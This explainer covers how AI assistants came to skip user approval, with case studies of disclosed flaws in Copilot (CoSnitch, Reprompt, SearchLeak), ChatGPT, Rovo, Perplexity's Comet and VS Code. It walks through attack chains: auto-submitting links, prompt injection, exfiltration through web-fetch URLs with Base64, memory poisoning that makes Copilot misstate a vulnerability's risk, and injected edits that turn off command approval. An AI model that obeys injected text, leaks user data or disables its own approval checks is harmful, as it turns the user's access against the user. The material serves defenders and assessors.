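# Undocumented options in AI assistants that skip user approval: how they arise, how they are found and how to close them

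## What user approval is, and what counts as skipping it

An AI assistant, such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude, is a program built around a language model that answers typed requests. Most current assistants can also carry out actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or running a command. Because they act with the user's own access, their makers add approval steps, which are points where the assistant must wait for the user's decision before continuing.

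Some assistants have also accepted undocumented options that let a request through without waiting for the user's approval. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) disclosed the best-known case, a flaw in Copilot that let a single link both fill in a prompt and send it. To judge whether another product has a similar problem, we need to know what the user was supposed to approve and when. This is easiest to see by following a single request from start to finish.

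### One request, two approvals

Suppose Maria has connected her mail and calendar to an assistant. She asks it to find the plumber's last invoice and put its due date in her calendar.

Submission approval is the user's act of sending a prompt before the assistant processes it. While a user types, the text stays in the input box in her browser and the assistant does nothing with it. When she presses Enter, the page sends the text to the company's server. The rest of the system treats that keypress as evidence that she wants the text processed, though hardly anyone thinks of it as a security control.

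The page sends the text in Maria's signed-in session. When she logged in earlier, her browser stored a token, usually a cookie, which it attaches to what the page sends. The token identifies her account to the server, but not who wrote the text.

The server now combines the company's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and Maria's new text into the model's input. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool (a function the assistant can call), and ordinary software around the model carries out the request, because the model cannot open a mailbox itself. Here the tool is a mail search. It runs through a connector, a link between the assistant and an outside account that uses access the user has granted. Maria granted this access weeks ago on her mail provider's consent screen. The provider then issued the assistant a token under OAuth, the usual standard for giving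 one service limited access to another. Copilot stores such grants and can use them during a conversation. Varonis found that with a Gmail grant, Copilot could read whole messages, including passwords people had emailed to each other.

The invoice comes back, its text is added to the model's input, and the model requests another tool, this time one that creates calendar entries. A careful product stops and shows Maria the entry with a button to accept it. Her click is action approval, which means consent to one particular action. Products differ in which actions need approval. According to Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code, its coding assistant, certain commands that only read files no longer trigger a permission prompt.

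Maria's consent to the connector was a different kind of approval. It covered a range of access for an indefinite time, and she gave it before anyone had written today's prompt. If the product does not ask before it reads mail, pressing Enter is the only remaining approval step before a prompt can reach her inbox. According to Varonis, the system assumes that the user initiated any connector call. That assumption is sound only if submission approval has not been skipped.

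### Links that carry a prompt

A web address can include URL parameters, which are extra values, usually after a question mark, that the page reads when it loads. The address of a search results page, for example, contains the search words. Several assistants accept a parameter that holds text for the input box, and an address with this parameter is a prompt-carrying link. These links have legitimate uses. Anthropic suggests putting links for Claude Code in monitoring alerts and incident instructions, so that the on-call engineer can open the right project with a diagnostic question already typed.

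Whether a product skips user approval depends on what it does with the text once it arrives. With prefilling, the product puts the text in the input box and leaves the user to send it. Claude Code, for example, does not run the prompt until the user presses Enter, and it displays a warning below the box that the prompt came from an external link. With automatic submission, the product runs the text as soon as the page loads, without any action by the user.

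ChatGPT's web page did the latter in 2025. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), by the security company Tenable, the parameter that carried the text also sent it, so an attacker needed no second option. Tenable reported this on 15 April. OpenAI released a fix to all users by the end of the month, but Tenable found in May that the problem persisted. On 11 July, OpenAI reported protections that used a browser-set header, which shows whether a request came from another site, to decide when to block automatic submission.

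The same parameter can behave differently in two products from one company, so its name doesn't show whether it will submit a prompt or only fill it in. Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* describes a flaw in Claude Desktop, the installed version of Anthropic's assistant, that made it submit a link's prompt immediately. On the claude.ai website, the parameter of the same name only prefilled the prompt box, according to Oasis Security's full technical report. Anthropic restored prefilling in version 1.1.2321 of the desktop program.

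### Prompt injection

A link is one way for an outsider's text to reach the model. If the assistant follows that text as if it were the user's instruction, this is called prompt injection. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection still ranks first on the 2026 list from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers. It is also listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaw maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE attributes the flaw to products building prompts in such a way that the model fails to distinguish user-supplied input from the developer's directives. This report is more concerned with the model's failure to distinguish the user from everyone else.

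The stranger's text can also be inside something that the assistant reads. For example, the plumber's invoice could contain an instruction to the model. In that case, Maria pressed Enter to send a harmless request of her own, and submission approval worked as designed, but it didn't cover the instruction in the invoice. Only action approval, or a limit on what the assistant can do, can stop the assistant from carrying out that instruction.

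### What counts as skipping

An undocumented option is a parameter, setting, command or interface that the product accepts but its public documentation does not describe. Such an option skips approval if it lets the assistant bypass an approval step that would otherwise apply, and the user did not decide to bypass it.

The Copilot flaw belongs on the submission side because one parameter prefilled the prompt and a second, undocumented one sent it. A setting can also bypass action approval. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a listing of vulnerability records, includes a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, a set of ready-made tools for building assistants. Amazon published the flaw in August 2026. A crafted prompt could use a tool that passed arguments to other tools to send the Python tool a setting meant for unattended use. Python code could then run on the host machine without the human consent the tool normally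 required. Version 0.8.5 fixes the flaw.

The harm comes from skipping approval, and ChatGPT's parameter would have been just as dangerous if it had been documented. The missing documentation matters in practice because an administrator cannot test, block or watch for a setting she has never heard of.

Three other things look similar and need different remedies.

The most common case is a documented mode that runs without asking. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code mentions "auto and bypass modes" in which some changes take effect without a question. A user who turns on such a mode has approved a whole class of actions in advance, perhaps rashly, so her approval has not been skipped. It has been skipped if a link, web page or downloaded file can turn the mode on for her, because then whoever created it makes the decision.

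An approval dialog can also appear on time but show the wrong thing, such as a harmless summary of a harmful command. The approval step still runs, but the user decides based on false information, so the fix is to correct what the dialog displays.

Persuading a model to ignore an instruction is different from skipping an approval step. Varonis gives an example of such persuasion from its earlier work on Copilot, an attack named Reprompt that got past the assistant's guardrails by asking twice. Guardrails of that sort are tendencies of the model, which the wording of a request can overcome. A properly built approval step is code that stops and waits whatever the model produces. Confusing the two leads people to respond to a hidden switch by giving the model better instructions, which doesn't remove the switch.

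### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for the underlying pattern, the "confused deputy", long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler (the program that turns source code into something the machine can run) collected usage statistics, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its own system directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

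Every part had done what its rules allowed. Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse to write to all other directories, because people have good reasons to write there, and it cannot keep a list of every sensitive file that anyone may add later. He argues that the compiler "serves two masters". It holds some authority from the user who runs it and some from the system, and it cannot specify which it is using for a given write. Hardy favours capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise access to it. The user then has to supply the access along with the name, so he cannot direct the compiler to write to a file that he has no access to himself.

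An assistant with connectors is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It legitimately holds Maria's session and her grants. An attacker who writes a malicious link has neither, but doesn't need them if the page will run his text under her name. Varonis says that neither Gmail nor OAuth was at fault, because Copilot read only what the user had allowed it to read. Unlike Hardy's user, who ran the compiler himself, the attacker never logs in, so he also needs Maria to click the link. A working approval step stops him from using Maria's authority, because it ties that use to something she did.

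MITRE's *CWE-441*, the catalogue entry for confused deputies, describes a product that fails to preserve the original source of a request when it passes the request on. It also notes that most vulnerabilities with an active attacker could be called confused deputies, since the attacked program nearly always has the authority already. The term therefore explains why the damage is as large as the user's own access, but it does not identify which line of code a developer needs to change.

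### Where these flaws sit in the CWE catalogue

Narrower classes do that better. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of the catalogue, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses. Three of them cover most of the cases discussed here.

MITRE's *CWE-912*, hidden functionality, is the broadest. It applies to a function that is absent from the documentation and the specification and that users cannot reach through any obvious interface. The function need not be malicious. MITRE includes shortcuts that developers add for their own convenience, because they give attackers more to target. The entry covers a whole category of flaws, so MITRE advises anyone classifying a real flaw to look for a more specific entry first.

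One candidate is MITRE's *CWE-489*, active debug code, which was titled "Leftover Debug Code" until 2020. It covers products that ship with their debugging functions still switched on. In MITRE's example, a login page stops checking the name and password if the address includes an optional debug parameter. The Copilot flaw has the same structure, except that the skipped check is the user pressing Enter. An outside researcher can often show that a function is hidden, but calling it leftover debug code requires knowing why someone wrote it, and usually only the vendor knows that.

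MITRE's *CWE-602* covers servers that rely on the client, here the browser page or desktop program, to enforce a rule. If only a script in the page waits for the user to press Enter, the server will process whatever the page sends. The fit is imperfect because MITRE has in mind an attacker who alters his own client, whereas someone who crafts a link makes the victim's unaltered client behave differently. MITRE also advises repeating every client-side check on the server, which is hard to do for a keypress because the server cannot observe it. OpenAI's use of the browser header was a partial substitute. The advice works well for action approval, because the server can hold back the email until a recorded decision arrives.

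Official records classify these cases differently. Microsoft filed the Copilot flaw under CWE-77, command injection, and the Amazon record is labeled as prompt injection. A search of vulnerability databases for hidden functionality will therefore miss both.

### Four invented cases

A bank's assistant accepts links that prefill a question. A tester adds a setting, which no help page mentions, to one of these links, and the page sends the question as soon as it loads. This is the central example of an undocumented option that skips submission approval. It belongs under CWE-912 (Hidden Functionality), and also under CWE-489 (Active Debug Code) if the bank's developers confirm that they left the setting in after testing.

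A programmer reads the manual, turns on a mode that lets her coding assistant run commands without asking, and loses a folder of work as a result. She approved all the commands in advance by turning the mode on, so the assistant did not skip her approval. If a file in a project she downloaded had turned the mode on instead, the assistant would have skipped her approval.

Suppose an office assistant has been instructed to check with the user before it sends email. The user asks it to summarize a supplier's web page, hidden text on the page tells it to send an email, and it sends the email without checking. This is prompt injection, but the assistant didn't skip an approval step, because the product had only the instruction and no code that waited for the user's answer. A search for hidden options would find nothing, and the fix is to build the missing step.

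The last case is harder to classify. A link prefills a prompt so long that its end is out of view in the input box. The prompt starts by asking for a recipe and ends by asking for something the user would never want. The user reads the top and presses Enter. By the definitions above, nothing skipped submission approval, because the product waited, the user acted, and the vendor documents the parameter. Yet the user approved text she had not seen. This case is realistic. Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* puts the cut-off for prefilled text at roughly 14,000 characters, or well over two thousand English words, and Oasis Security's earlier attack on claude.ai relied on a prefilled prompt whose harmful part the user could not see.

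This case belongs with the misleading dialogs because the approval step exists but is displayed badly. Anthropic treats it that way in Claude Code, where a warning for prompts over 1,000 characters gives the length and tells the user to scroll through the whole text before sending it. An assessor who checks only that the page waits for Enter will pass a product with this defect, so the test must include at least one prompt longer than the box.

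## The Copilot flaw of 2026: a link option that ran a prompt without a keypress

Varonis named the Copilot flaw CoSnitch and reported it to Microsoft in December 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and both companies published their accounts on 18 August 2026. The flaw is numbered CVE-2026-24301 in the CVE list, the public register of known software flaws, and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Neither company has seen evidence that an attacker used it.

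CoSnitch covers three weaknesses. Copilot submitted the prompt in a link without waiting for the user, its web-fetch tool could send private data to a stranger's server, and text from a web page could enter the memory Copilot keeps about each user. An attacker could use each for a different purpose, and no single check would have stopped everything Varonis demonstrated.

### Which Copilot had the flaw

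CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant at copilot.microsoft.com, which Microsoft lists in its advisory as "Copilot Web". Microsoft 365 Copilot is a separate product for workplaces that draws on a company's own mail and documents.

Some press coverage attributes the flaw to the wrong Copilot product. *Copilot випадково відкрив хакерам секретну команду*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, places it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, although it gives the consumer product's web address a few lines later. An article on the United Nations University website distinguishes the two products and adds that the enterprise version had separate flaws, since patched. One flaw in the enterprise version was SearchLeak, which Varonis also found in 2026.

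The confusion is understandable, because Varonis warns of data leaving "enterprises" and writes about enterprise users who connect Gmail or Google Drive. A flaw in the consumer assistant could still expose company data if employees use it at work or connect it to accounts that hold work material. An administrator who checks only the Microsoft 365 Copilot settings would then miss the exposed accounts.

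### From the click to the stolen email

The attack started with a link to Microsoft's real site that carried the attacker's prompt in a parameter called q and added a second, undocumented parameter called autorun. Varonis found that with q alone, the page filled the input box and waited for the user to press Enter, but with both parameters it submitted the prompt as soon as it loaded. The link could arrive by email, in a chat or as a QR code. The usual advice to check the domain before clicking would not have helped, since the domain was genuine.

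If Maria had clicked such a link, her browser would have opened Copilot in her signed-in session. Copilot would have processed the attacker's text with access to her chat history, stored memory and connectors. According to Varonis, the prompt and any later steps ran to completion even when the victim closed the tab right after it loaded. This suggests that the page only had to send the text and that Microsoft's servers then carried out the prompt.

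At this point the attacker's prompt is running in Maria's account, but he can't see the answer, which appears on her screen. He gets the data out through Copilot's web-fetch tool, which lets users ask for a summary of a web page. To fetch a page, the tool sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and servers commonly log the addresses that visitors request. The malicious prompt makes Copilot write the stolen data into an address on the attacker's server and then fetch that address. The attacker reads the data from his server's log.

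Varonis also had Copilot encode the data in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Encoded text fits into a web address, and a filter that scans outgoing requests for passwords is less likely to recognise a password in that form. To a network monitor, the request looks like any other that Copilot makes to fetch a page for a summary.

In the example Varonis published, Copilot looked up the latest message in a connected Gmail account and sent out only the sender's address, though the same access would have covered whole messages. If the victim had no connectors, the attacker would be limited to what the victim had shared with Copilot in earlier sessions, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

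The memory weakness involved Copilot's ability to store notes about a user and use them in later conversations. Varonis published a web page with a hidden instruction and asked Copilot to summarise the page. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary but also saved the instruction to memory. In one demonstration, a planted note led Copilot to tell the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk.

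A note planted in Copilot's memory survives a password change, a forced sign-out and re-enrolling the device, because none of these steps alters that memory. Incident responders therefore need to inspect the memory separately. The user can delete the note in the memory settings, as Varonis explains, though most users never look there. Varonis therefore overstates the problem when it also describes the note as lasting forever.

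### Which check would have stopped it

If Copilot had ignored the autorun parameter and waited for a keypress, one click would not have been enough for the theft. The link would only have filled in the prompt, and the attacker would still have needed Maria to send it, though he might have talked her into doing so. OpenAI's browser-header check for ChatGPT acted at the same point.

A check on the web-fetch tool would also have prevented the theft of the email, if it had refused any address built from the user's private data. Unlike requiring a keypress, this check also covers malicious instructions in a page that Copilot reads. But the attacker's prompt would still have run in the user's account, and Varonis lists other uses for that, such as writing to Copilot's memory of her or changing what Copilot tells her in later sessions.

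Neither check would have prevented the memory write as Varonis demonstrated it. The user had sent the request herself, as with the plumber's invoice, and the instruction could do its damage without sending any data out. To prevent it, Copilot would have had to ask her before saving the note.

Varonis's published demonstrations of CoSnitch show two attacks, although it sums up CoSnitch as three vulnerabilities and one click. One attack steals data through a link, and the other plants a memory through a page that the victim chooses to summarise. An attacker could combine them, since a link's prompt can ask for a summary of a malicious page, and Tenable described this combination for ChatGPT. Varonis has not published a run that uses all three weaknesses together. When assessing a different assistant, the three need separate tests, because a product that passes the link test may still fail the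 memory test.

### What the official entries add

Microsoft published a single CVE entry for all of this and classified it as information disclosure. The entry doesn't mention a link, a hidden parameter or memory, so a reader could not work out what went wrong from the entry alone.

The score of 8.8 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much harm it can do. Microsoft rated the attack as simple and possible over a network without an account on the target, but dependent on some action by the victim. An otherwise identical flaw that needed no click would score 9.8.

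Microsoft also gave the highest rating to all three kinds of harm in the formula, which are loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Stolen email explains the confidentiality rating, and altered memory could explain the integrity rating. But nothing Varonis describes would make Copilot unavailable, and with no harm to availability the score would fall to 8.1. Both scores count as "High" on the CVSS scale. Microsoft rated the flaw "Critical" on its own severity scale, so accounts of CoSnitch use both words.

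The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds its own analysis to CVE entries, had not yet published a check of that score. It still listed the flaw as "Awaiting Analysis" in the copy reproduced in *CVE-2026-24301* (2026), a page on OpenCVE, which gathers vulnerability records from several sources. The page also carries a machine-written summary that wrongly claims no vendor fix exists and recommends blocking Copilot Web until a patch arrives. According to Microsoft, the flaw is fully mitigated and customers don't need to do anything.

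TechRadar confirms that Microsoft made the change on its servers, so customers have no version number to check and have to take the fix on trust. Microsoft has not explained what it changed. It may have removed the autorun parameter, kept it for some uses or restricted what a submitted prompt can do. The exact date is slightly uncertain because Varonis dates the patches to 18 August, while Microsoft's advisory of the same day describes the flaw as already mitigated. Some of the work may have gone live earlier.

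The "no action required" advice also leaves out what Varonis found about memory. A note planted before the fix would remain until the user or Microsoft deleted it, and Microsoft has not announced a clean-up. The risk is probably small, since nobody knows of a real attack. Checking Copilot's memory settings takes a minute and is a sensible precaution for anyone who used Copilot to summarise unfamiliar pages during those eight months.

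Varonis has seen no evidence that the flaw was exploited, but this proves little, because Varonis also argues that ordinary security tools would not notice the attack. Microsoft is in a better position to check, because its servers received every request. If it kept the logs, it could search them for the parameter. Microsoft marked the flaw as not exploited without explaining how it checked. The right wording is therefore "no known exploitation", since undetected attacks remain possible.

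Microsoft's advisory credits three people with finding the flaw, a detail most of the coverage missed. One is Lior Adar of Varonis, and *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted* (Alger, 2026) attributes the research to him. The others are Anshuman Goel, who works at Microsoft, and Spandan Pokhrel, for whom Microsoft lists no employer. Microsoft doesn't specify who found which part. Goel and Pokhrel may have reported only the fetch or memory problem, or they may have found the autorun parameter without asking Copilot about it. In the second case, asking Copilot was not the only way to find the flaw.

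### Reprompt, the flaw before it

Before CoSnitch, an attack called Reprompt had also used a link to run a prompt in Copilot Personal. Varonis reported it to Microsoft in August 2025, and Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported on 14 January that Microsoft had fixed it.

Taler (2026) explains in *Reprompt* that a link with only the q parameter made Copilot process the parameter's text as though the user had typed it and pressed Enter. The attack needed no hidden option and also worked without connectors. It took the user's name, location and details from earlier conversations, all of which Copilot already had.

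Copilot had protections against data leaving through web fetches. It usually required a plausible reason before fetching an address, and it could remove sensitive text from the address first. Taler found that the removal applied only to the initial request. When he had Copilot twice fetch an address containing a made-up secret phrase, it removed the phrase the first time but sent it unchanged the second time. Taler suspects that Microsoft limited the check to save processing time.

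The attack then continued from the attacker's server. Each page Copilot fetched contained the next instruction, so the attacker could choose each request after seeing the previous answer. A defender who inspected the original link would have found only the first step. As with CoSnitch, closing the chat didn't end the attack. Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected.

In both Reprompt and CoSnitch, therefore, a link submits its own text and a web fetch then carries data out. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, a month before the Reprompt fix became public. It has not said whether CoSnitch's data path still worked after that fix, so CoSnitch doesn't prove that Microsoft's repair of the fetch protection failed. The change in how links submitted their text is easier to trace.

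### What the q parameter did, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft's assistant accepted prompts from links before it was called Copilot. In May 2023 a post on Microsoft's question forum, *iOS/Android url schemes for deep linking into the Bing AI chatbot (Bing\Edge)* (angdev, 2023), described a link that made the Bing and Edge apps open the Bing chatbot, Copilot's predecessor, and answer a request. The user complained that the behaviour kept changing with updates. In August the same user reported a form of the link that worked in four browsers and apps, with one parameter for the text and a separate one for sending it.

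Varonis found the same arrangement in Copilot more than two years later, under a different name. The earlier case is the closest thing to a previous public mention of the Copilot option. Searches of the open web find no reference to a Copilot parameter called autorun from before August 2026, though they would miss deleted pages and internal documents.

People had ordinary reasons to want such links. In *How can I invoke copilot.microsoft.com programmatically via an API*, posted on the same forum, ChrisCottrell-8918 (2024) asked for a way to let users pick an item from a menu and have the full prompt sent to Copilot for them. Nobody from Microsoft answered. By January 2025, the how-to article *Chat faster with AI Chatbots from Chrome's Address Bar* listed Copilot's q link with those of ChatGPT, Claude and others, so that readers could query any of them from the browser's address bar.

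When Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, the link option q alone was enough to submit the prompt. On 7 November 2025, a user complained that this kind of link had stopped working. Copilot had previously placed the text in the chat box, but now it displayed the text at the top of the page and left the box empty, and users needed an extra click to start a conversation (Jeloudev, 2025, *Copilot Web App*). Twelve days later, another user wrote that he would stay with other assistants until the feature returned.

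Jeloudev asked whether Microsoft had made the change on purpose, but no Microsoft staff replied. The only response that looked official came from the forum's automated assistant, which agreed that the change "appears to be a regression" but added that it had no information about the cause. That reply only repeated the user's theory, so it is not evidence that the change was an accident.

Then came Varonis' account of CoSnitch, in which q by itself only prefilled the box.

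These accounts don't fully agree. Jeloudev saw an empty box in November, whereas Varonis saw a filled one in tests that led to a report in December. Microsoft may have restored prefilling in between, or it may have given different users different versions of the page, as large websites often do. Varonis didn't publish its description until August 2026, so the sentence about q may reflect a later test. Jeloudev also wrote that q used to fill the box, but he didn't say that it used to run the text. His complaint about the extra click is only weak evidence that the text was once submitted automatically.

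### Did Microsoft close one route and leave another open?

The sequence of events suggests that after the Reprompt report, Microsoft stopped the q parameter from submitting prompts but overlooked a second parameter that did the same thing. This is an inference, as neither Microsoft nor Varonis has said so.

The dates support it reasonably well. If Varonis's two descriptions were accurate when it sent its reports, q stopped submitting prompts sometime between August and December 2025. Jeloudev noticed a change to the same parameter in that period. The Reprompt fix became public later, in January, but a company can change one part of a product months before announcing that the whole flaw is fixed. Reprompt also involved the faulty fetch protection, which needed its own repair.

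Copilot's answers to the researchers suggest the same thing. PC Gamer's *Copilot was bamboozled into revealing how to hack itself, security researchers claim* notes that Copilot described autorun as an option that supposedly no longer worked. If that description came from real information about the product, someone at Microsoft had tried to disable the option and failed. But the researchers could test only two parts of the description. Copilot was right that the parameter existed and wrong that it was disabled, so the rest of what it told them about the option's history is poor evidence.

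The Reprompt fix may instead have created the autorun option, which would fit the same dates. Microsoft may have wanted to keep automatic submission for its own use, such as links from another Microsoft product. It could have moved the behaviour from q to a new parameter that it expected outsiders not to find. The 2023 Bing link is slight evidence against this, because it shows that Microsoft had already thought of a separate parameter for sending, and Copilot might have inherited one. However, nobody has shown a connection between the two parameters.

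The changes may also have been unrelated. Microsoft redesigned Copilot's web page repeatedly, and a redesign could have broken q by accident in November.

Saved copies of the scripts on Copilot's web page could help decide between these explanations. If a copy from before August 2025 contained code for autorun, the option was older than the Reprompt report, so Microsoft could not have created it as part of the fix. If the code first appeared in the autumn, the replacement theory would be much more likely. No one has published such a comparison.

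Whether the option was old or new, a tester who checked the Reprompt fix by opening the original link would have seen the text waiting in the box, or an empty box, and concluded that Copilot now required a keypress. That would have been true for the original link, but a link that used the other option would have run its prompt without one.

### What remains unexplained

Microsoft has not explained why the autorun option existed. It could have been a shortcut for testers, part of an integration with another product or a feature that the company abandoned before announcing it. The requests on its forum show that some people wanted a feature like this. Martinko, in *AI Plus*, offers a browser add-on that takes a query from a link, fills it in and sends it to Bing Chat or Copilot. In other software, the function is a normal, documented feature. LibreChat's *Query Parameters*, part of the manual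 for a chat program that works with models from several companies, describes a parameter that sends the prompt automatically and that administrators can turn off. The Copilot option is therefore not evidence of bad intent or unusual carelessness.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft ever documented the option. Varonis calls it undocumented, and the lack of earlier public mentions is consistent with that, but a partner page or an internal guide could still have described it.

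It is unclear how Copilot came to produce the name "autorun". The model could have learned it from its training data, or Microsoft could have included it in the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. Copilot might also have retrieved it from a web page or an internal document while answering. Or it could have guessed, since "autorun" is an obvious name for such a parameter and programmers have used the word for decades. Varonis published a summary of its conversation with Copilot and a screenshot, but not the full exchange, and it doesn't report how many other parameters Copilot suggested that didn't work. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether Copilot had reliable information about its own design or produced one correct name among several wrong ones.

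## How options that skip approval get into assistants

Microsoft has not explained why Copilot accepted the autorun parameter, but flaws in other assistants show how such options arise. Most began as conveniences that users had good reason to want. They became flaws when the product let a link, a file, another program or the model itself supply the approval that should have come from the user. Many of these options were not hidden, and several appeared in the vendor's manuals or release notes.

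### Links that run their own text

A link can fill in an assistant's prompt to save the user typing, and it can also send the prompt to save a keypress. Search engines have worked this way for decades, running the query in a link as soon as someone opens it. The worst a stranger can do with a search link is show someone unwanted results. An assistant that follows the same convention may search the user's mail, so letting a link send a prompt without the user's approval is much riskier.

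OpenAI deliberately created ChatGPT's q parameter so that users could prompt ChatGPT by visiting a web address, according to Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025). Tenable doesn't mention whether OpenAI documented it, but the format was public by January 2025, when a how-to article listed it for use in Chrome's address bar. Tenable found that two more parameters let the sender of a link choose the model and turn on web search.

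Tenable's research also shows why a link can be more useful to an attacker than a malicious web page. When ChatGPT opens a page, it has a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, read it. SearchGPT has no access to the user's memories or conversation, so hostile text on the page should do little harm. Tenable got around this limit by making SearchGPT end its answer with new instructions, which ChatGPT then followed. A link didn't require this extra step, because its text reached ChatGPT directly as the user's own message.

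When its first fix failed, OpenAI asked Tenable's researchers for ideas. The header check it eventually chose lets a product block automatic submission when the link comes from another website, while still allowing it for users who start from their own address bar.

Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, including Jira and Confluence, had a similar parameter for its chat box. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that clicking a crafted link ran the attacker's text without a warning or confirmation, and that nothing in the session showed the text had come from outside. Varonis calls the prompt "pre-filled" in places, but it also writes that Rovo ran such parameters automatically. This is supported by a report on Bugcrowd, a service through which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*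 describes Rovo executing the text as a genuine query when a signed-in user opened the link.

The Rovo link was easy to use against strangers because an attacker could leave out the organisation identifier that Atlassian's addresses usually contain, and Atlassian would fill in the user's default organisation. Rovo also included a research agent that could visit arbitrary websites over several steps, which gave the attacker a way to send data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* says that sending data this way would have left a trail resembling ordinary research. Rovo can connect to more than 50 platforms, and Varonis found that customers could not fully uninstall it.

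loacker reported the flaw in November 2025, received $6,000 in January 2026 and saw it marked as resolved on 8 July, eight months after the report. Atlassian made the change on its servers, and loacker confirmed that the links no longer ran their text. Varonis also mentions Bugcrowd in its account of the disclosure but doesn't name loacker, so there may have been one report or two. Neither account mentions whether Atlassian had documented the parameter.

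Microsoft 365 Copilot had a less obvious version of the problem. Its enterprise search page accepted search words through a q parameter, as search pages usually do. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) showed that Copilot also followed those words as instructions. Nobody needed to add a switch for automatic submission, because the page already ran the search as it loaded. That behavior is fairly harmless until a language model with access to the user's mail handles the search words.

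Taler combined this with two older kinds of web flaw to get the data out. Copilot's page converted HTML in an answer to plain text only once the answer was complete, so the browser could act on an image tag and request the image while the answer was still arriving. The page allowed images only from approved sites, but these included Bing, whose image search would fetch an attacker-supplied address containing the stolen text.

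Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and patched it under CVE-2026-42824. Taler doesn't say whether the patch stopped q from acting as a prompt or only blocked the route by which data leaked, and he doesn't say whether Microsoft had documented the parameter. After Reprompt, he was surprised that the technique also worked in the enterprise product. An assessor should therefore repeat the link test in every product a company sells and on every field whose text reaches the model, including fields nobody thinks of as chat boxes.

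### Internal interfaces left reachable

The parts of an assistant need ways to send each other requests. For example, an AI browser that uses tools on the user's computer needs some part that can start programs there. Developers build internal interfaces for this and expect only their own code to call them. It is a mistake to rely on that expectation instead of making the interface itself check that the user has approved the request.

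The disclosed case is Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which the browser security company SquareX studied in 2025. The two companies still disagree about it. According to SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, Comet came with two built-in extensions that its extensions page did not list and that users could not disable. One carried out the assistant's actions and the other collected data about the browser. SquareX found an interface that let the first extension run any command on the computer, which ordinary browsers forbid.

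The interface was meant to support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. In MCP, a program called a server supplies the tools and often runs on the user's machine. Perplexity had partly documented the interface, though SquareX called it hidden. SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity's Comet browser enables full device takeover* (2025) reported that the documentation covered only the interface's purpose.

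Only pages on Perplexity's domain could communicate with the two extensions. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* explains that an attacker would therefore have had to break into Perplexity's systems or hijack an extension, for example by running a script on Perplexity's site or tampering with network traffic. SquareX used an easier method in its demonstration, manually installing a fake copy of the data-collecting extension. The fake extension put a script into Perplexity's page, the script passed a command to the other extension, and Comet then ran ransomware.

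Perplexity called this "fake security research". In its reply, printed in TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, it objected that users would have to turn on developer mode and load the malware themselves. It also said that users choose the exact command when they install a local MCP server and must confirm any later command. SquareX answered that its researchers never saw a request for permission and that three outside researchers had repeated the attack. SquareX says it first reported the problem to Perplexity on 4 November, but Perplexity says it received a link to a document it couldn't open and got no answer when it asked for access.

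Perplexity has a point about the demonstration, because someone who can install a fake extension on a computer has already completed most of an attack. The video is therefore weak evidence that an attack could be carried out remotely. It is better evidence that the interface let whoever controlled an extension control the whole machine.

Both companies could also be right about consent. Comet may have asked for approval on the screen where users add a server, which a script calling the interface directly would have bypassed. The fix is consistent with this guess. After an update that Perplexity didn't announce, SquareX's demonstration failed with a message that local MCP was not enabled, which suggests that the interface now checks a setting before it runs anything, whoever calls it. Perplexity described its changes as a precaution.

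### Approval settings that the assistant can change

Coding assistants run many small commands, and approving every one is tedious. In March 2025 Microsoft added a setting to its code editor, VS Code, that let the editor's assistant, GitHub Copilot, use all its tools without asking for approval. Visual Studio Code's *March 2025 (version 1.99)* (2025) documents the setting as experimental and warns that users who turn it on lose the chance to cancel destructive actions.

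VS Code allowed the setting that skips approval to be stored in a project's own settings file, which Copilot could edit without approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains how an attacker could exploit this flaw. The attacker placed instructions in a source file or web page for Copilot to add the setting to the project's file. VS Code applied the change at once and stopped asking for consent, and Copilot then ran the attacker's command on the developer's computer.

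VS Code required approval for commands but not for file edits, which a user can normally undo. An edit could switch off the approval requirement, so commands could then run without approval too. VS Code showed the user buttons to keep or undo each edit, but GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* reports that the "keep" button did nothing, because VS Code had already saved the file. A GitHub researcher exploited the same delay between saving and review in another way, by having Copilot change how an MCP server started. VS Code launched the program he had chosen before he could review the edit.

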